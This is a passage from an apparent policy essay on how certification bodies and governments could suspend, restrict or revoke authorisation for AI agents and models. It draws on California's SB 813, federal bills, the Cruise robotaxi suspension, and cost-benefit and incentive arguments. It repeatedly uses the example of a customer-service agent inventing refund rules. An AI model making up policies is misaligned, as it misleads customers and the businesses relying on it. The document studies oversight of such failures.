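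In return, the bill offered developers protection from lawsuits. If a model injured someone while it was certified, the certificate was a defence against any claim except intentional misconduct. The committee thought this would discourage safety work. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks, and a deployer would have a reason not to look, because a company that knew nothing could hardly have caused harm intentionally. Certifiers that competed for customers would also be tempted to lower their standards.

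A group of advocacy organisations also noticed that the defence would hold even if the certifier had already begun to decertify the developer. The defence would have made certifiers more reluctant to decertify a client, because the client would have lost its legal protection as well as its certificate. The bill's author agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a court could set aside on contrary evidence.

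Later versions removed much more. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the bill as of June 2026, when it would have created a state commission to write safety standards, including criteria for deciding whether a system needed monitoring or reassessment after release. The governor signed the final version, which no longer included the commission, on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

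| | March 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for AI models | Yes | None |
| Incident reports to the certifier | Every certifier needed a plan for them | No provision |
| Updates | Thresholds for renewed certification | No provision |
| Loss of status | Certifiers had to decertify models that fell short | The state can suspend or end a verifier's designation |
| Effect in court | A defence to most claims | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

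The enacted law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or ending their designation. No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The law therefore keeps a power to suspend, but only for verifiers. It does not provide for a certificate that a verifier could suspend when a model turns out to be unsafe.

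McNerney's office also calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, but LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) lists a Virginia bill on licensing such organisations as enacted in April. CIO Dive reports that a companion California law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

The case for going this slowly is reasonable. By July 2026 California had not enacted any of several bills that would have made independent AI audits compulsory. Industry groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. A state could do a lot of damage by letting unqualified certifiers suspend products, so it makes sense to establish who is competent first. The enacted criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add another, such as whether a verifier reviews reports from use and corrects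 its earlier findings. Until it does, the law lacks the connection that the first version required.

### Federal bills that would let the government block a model

Several federal bills from 2026 would give the government power over the model itself, but none is law. The most detailed is the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised. Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

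The July text is worth studying for its procedure, because the bill's authors had to combine speed with fairness:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
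4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order has to state the conditions for lifting it. Unless it states otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model that the developer makes later, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model. A certification body could adopt both rules.

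The same bill comes closest to requiring that a certificate be reopened. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier. If new information led the verifier to conclude that an earlier favourable assessment was no longer valid, it would have seven days to inform the government and the developer. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the verifier another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill does not specify which reports should prompt a verifier to reassess a developer, although the government could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident.

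Other proposals have less detail or aim only at emergencies. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act instead want to let states adopt stronger rules. Their outline includes incident reporting and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

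These powers would have been relevant in June 2026, when the government, lacking a procedure designed for the purpose, used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. They would not help with ordinary failures, such as an agent inventing refund rules, which the certification body's own rules would still have to address.

### The suspension of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has had to decide whether an AI system could keep its authorisation after a serious incident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

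Cruise met the department the next day. According to the department, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The department learned of it from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test cars with a human driver on board.

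Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm it hired to investigate later found that staff had meant to show the video without explaining it, that poor internet connections had disrupted some briefings with officials, and that staff who knew about the dragging had failed to point it out.

The consequences went beyond the permits. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash, and its chief executive resigned. A year later the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

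The software change came about five weeks after the crash, so the technical fault alone need not have ended the business. The incomplete account did more lasting damage, because a regulator that can't trust a company's reports can't judge how likely the next accident is. It would have to assume the worst or investigate everything itself. A certification body should therefore treat a misleading report as a ground for suspension separate from the original fault.

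The suspension also followed a single crash with an unusual sequence of events. One crash was enough, without a statistical pattern, because the video showed exactly what the car had done and every other car in the fleet ran the same software.

The department had used a milder measure two months earlier. After one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine in August 2023, it asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. That measure depended on Cruise's cooperation, but new rules the department drafted in 2025 would let it formally impose restrictions short of suspension, such as limits on how many cars a company may run, where and how fast they may drive, and in what weather. An AI agent could be restricted in similar ways, by giving it fewer conversations, lower payment limits or fewer tools, or by requiring a human to approve each action.

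### A rule for acting before the facts are certain

A certification body often has to act before it knows whether a fault is real. It can compare the harm that a measure would probably prevent with what the measure would cost:

act if *p* × *a* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *H* is the harm it would do before the investigation ends, *a* is the share of that harm the measure would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the measure to everyone who relies on the agent. *H* and *C* must be in the same units, such as thousands of dollars.

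Suppose a suspension costs 100 and prevents all the harm, while a restriction costs 20 and prevents 80% of it. The table shows the expected gain from each in two cases.

| | Suspend | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.3, *H* = 200 | 60 − 100 = −40 | 48 − 20 = 28 |
| *p* = 0.5, *H* = 1,000 | 500 − 100 = 400 | 400 − 20 = 380 |

In the first case, suspension would do more harm than good, and the restriction is worth having. In the second, the danger is large enough that the remaining 20% of the harm outweighs the extra cost, so suspension is slightly better.

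The choice depends on the expected harm, *p* × *H*. With these costs, a restriction is worthwhile when the expected harm is above 25, because it prevents 80% of the harm, and 80% of 25 is 20, the cost of the restriction. Suspension is better above 400, where the 20% of harm that a restriction fails to prevent exceeds the additional 80 that suspension costs. A certification body that could only suspend certificates would wait until the expected harm reached 100, so it would do nothing between 25 and 100, where a restriction would help. This is a strong argument for having milder measures available.

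The probability is difficult to estimate, and a proportional reporting ratio doesn't provide it. A better source would be the certification body's own history. If 12 of its last 40 signals with similar evidence turned out to be real faults, 0.3 is a fair starting point. The estimate need not be precise. When *H* is 200, a restriction is the best choice for any probability above 12.5%. When *H* is 1,000, the best choice switches from restriction to suspension at 40%, but near that point the two are worth almost the same, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

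The rule leaves out several things that should affect the decision:

- **Who pays.** A suspension that costs the airline 100 and saves its passengers 90 fails the test, even though the airline caused the problem and the passengers did not.
- **Rare disasters.** A certain loss of 200 and a 1% chance of losing 20,000 have the same average. A certification body may reasonably be more afraid of the second, particularly if the loss includes deaths.
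- **What replaces the agent.** If passengers switch to a well-staffed telephone line, suspension avoids the harm. If the airline switches to an older, uncertified agent, it may increase the harm.
- **New evidence.** The calculation treats the decision as final, but a tester may be able to replay the reported conversation within a day. A one-day restriction costs little, and the probability may be close to 0 or 1 by the next morning.
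- **Whether the certificate is true.** Once an investigator has confirmed that an agent breaks a certified requirement, no calculation can justify keeping the certificate unchanged. A regulator can leave a harmful drug on the market because its benefits are greater, but a certificate is a statement of fact. The certification body can correct it with a notice or a narrower scope if suspension would be excessive.

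The share of harm avoided, *a*, also depends on whether deployers respond to a suspension. If deployers representing half the agent's traffic ignore it, the suspension can avoid at most half the harm, which in the second case reduces the benefit from 500 to 250.

### Automatic triggers or judgement

A certification body could do the arithmetic for each case, or it could set automatic triggers with fixed consequences in advance. Automatic triggers are quick, nobody can argue their way out of them, and the certificate holder knows what to expect. But a flood of reports after a news story can set off a fixed trigger just as a dangerous fault can.

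The number of false alarms matters too. Suppose a certification body monitors 500 agents, each with a sequential test that has a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. Over the life of the programme, we would expect up to 25 agents without the fault to trigger an alarm by chance. Investigating them is tolerable, but suspending them would soon make the certificate worthless to honest companies.

Automatic consequences work best where the facts are hard to dispute. The certification body can automatically suspend a certificate if the holder misses a deadline for containing a fault, refuses to hand over logs, or runs a version that the certificate does not cover. A statistical alarm should automatically open an investigation, with a fixed date for a decision. The certification body should still use its judgement when deciding whether to suspend a certificate because the agent is unsafe, and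 it should publish its reasons so that it has to treat similar cases alike.

Speed and fairness conflict most at the start. A company that loses its certificate over a false report may lose customers before anyone hears its side, but passengers can lose money while the company prepares its defence. The federal bill's approach of acting provisionally and hearing the developer soon afterwards would also suit certificates. One member of staff could impose a restriction for up to 14 days. The holder would see the evidence at once and have three days to reply, and a colleague who had no part in the decision would then confirm or lift the restriction. Suspension could require two people to agree, and withdrawal could require a panel. A restriction that nobody confirmed in time would lapse, so the holder would not stay restricted merely because the review was late.

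The conditions for restoring a certificate should be just as definite. The holder needs to know which retests the agent must pass and the deadline for the certification body's response. Otherwise, a suspension meant to last two weeks could last for months.

A certificate holder has a strong reason to appeal a suspension, but nobody represents the people at risk when the certification body decides not to act. People who report a failure should be able to ask for a second opinion on that decision. Most will not ask, so an independent reviewer could also re-examine a random sample of the reports that led to no action.

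### How to punish faults without punishing reports

If any report can lead to a company losing its certificate, companies will report less. For example, suppose a company discovers a fault that outsiders have a 20% chance of finding on their own. The certification body will suspend the certificate whether the company reports the fault or outsiders find it, and a suspension costs the company 100. Reporting then costs 100 and staying silent costs 20 on average, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet.

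Now suppose that a prompt report leads to a restriction that costs the holder 20, while concealment, if discovered, leads to withdrawal and costs 500. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs 100 on average, so the holder should report. The same is true whenever the chance of discovery is above 4% (20/500). Outside tests and complaints made directly to the certification body help to keep the chance above that level.

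A certification body should therefore decide how much to restrict the agent based on the fault's danger to users, and decide separately whether to add a penalty based on the holder's conduct. A holder that promptly reports a dangerous fault may still have to accept a suspension, but the certification body can retest its agent ahead of others and state publicly that the holder reported the fault itself. Legal protection for candid reports would also help, though a certification body can't grant it.

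A high number of reports should never be a ground for action by itself, because it may only reflect a diligent holder.

Rivals may file false reports, and a screenshot is easy to fake, so a report without a matching log should lead only to a request for the log, unless the possible harm is grave. A rival may also find a real fault by deliberately attacking the agent, and its motive doesn't affect whether the certificate is true.

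### Certifiers that depend on the companies they certify

Certification bodies usually earn their fees from the companies whose certificates they may have to suspend, so they may be tempted to be lenient. The temptation is greater after certification than before, because a suspension can lose a client and also suggests that the original assessment missed something.

California's new law lets a verifier take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result and the company does not control the verifier. These conditions bar a company from openly buying a favourable result, but a verifier that suspends too many certificates can still expect to lose clients.

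Competition between verifiers might help. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, calls for a competitive market of verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom has an interest in such a market, since it sponsored SB 813, a 2025 bill, and hoped to become a certifier under it. Competition is a plausible way to deal with common failures, because if agents certified by one body invent refund rules five times as often as those certified by another, buyers can learn which certificate to trust. But it would work badly for catastrophes, since a careless verifier could go for years without one and look as good as a careful rival.

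Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved failed to control catastrophic risk adequately. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give a verifier a good reason to reopen its own findings before somebody else does. But the bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence would be almost the only consequence they had to fear.

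Funding from a common source would address the incentive more directly. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments fund independent evaluators or arrange pooled funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The shared fund suggested earlier for investigations could also pay a panel to decide on suspensions, even if clients continued to pay for the original tests. Such a panel would be particularly useful for AIUC, which both issues the certificate and sells the related insurance. Selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to avoid unsafe agents, but also a reason not to announce that an agent it insures is unsafe.

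Certificates also need review when the certifier proves unreliable. In the EU, a notified body that loses its designation must inform the providers concerned within ten days. The supervising authority then assesses the effect on the certificates the body issued and reports within three months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*. Because three months is a long time to rely on a doubtful certificate, the authority could start with agents that handle money or medical questions and have another body retest them within weeks.

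### Telling the people who rely on the certificate

A supplier may sell the same certified agent to 300 companies. If the certification body only changes an entry on its website, most of those companies will not notice.

The certification body should therefore keep a contact for every deployer that registers its reliance on the certificate, and require the certificate holder to pass the notice on to other deployers. The notice should identify the affected versions, describe the failure, recommend an immediate step, such as disconnecting the refund tool, and give the date of the next update. If the fault would help attackers, the certification body can send the first notice privately to deployers and leave out the details until they have had time to act.

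Even a good notice may go unread if it arrives at night, but a machine-readable certificate could take effect without anyone reading it. The certification body would publish a digitally signed file with the certificate's status, its scope and the identifiers of the versions it covers. The airline's payment system would check that file before accepting a refund from the agent. If the certificate no longer covered refunds, the system would reject the request and pass the customer to staff.

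Authorities that issue certificates vouching for websites' identities can already revoke them, and browsers can check for revocations. Some authorities also issue certificates that last only a few days, so a certificate they decline to renew soon expires. Revocable authorisation for the behaviour of AI agents remains a proposal, and it would give the certification body much more power. A mistaken suspension would immediately interrupt a service instead of starting a discussion between the airline and its supplier. In the decision rule, both the harm that acting prevents and the harm it causes would increase.

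The length of the authorisation matters for the same reason. If it lasts 24 hours, a suspended agent could keep issuing refunds for up to a day. If it lasts ten minutes, a short failure of the certification body's servers could stop every certified agent from issuing refunds, and an attacker would have a good reason to cause such a failure. The airline could reduce both risks by using short authorisations only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and longer ones for everything else.
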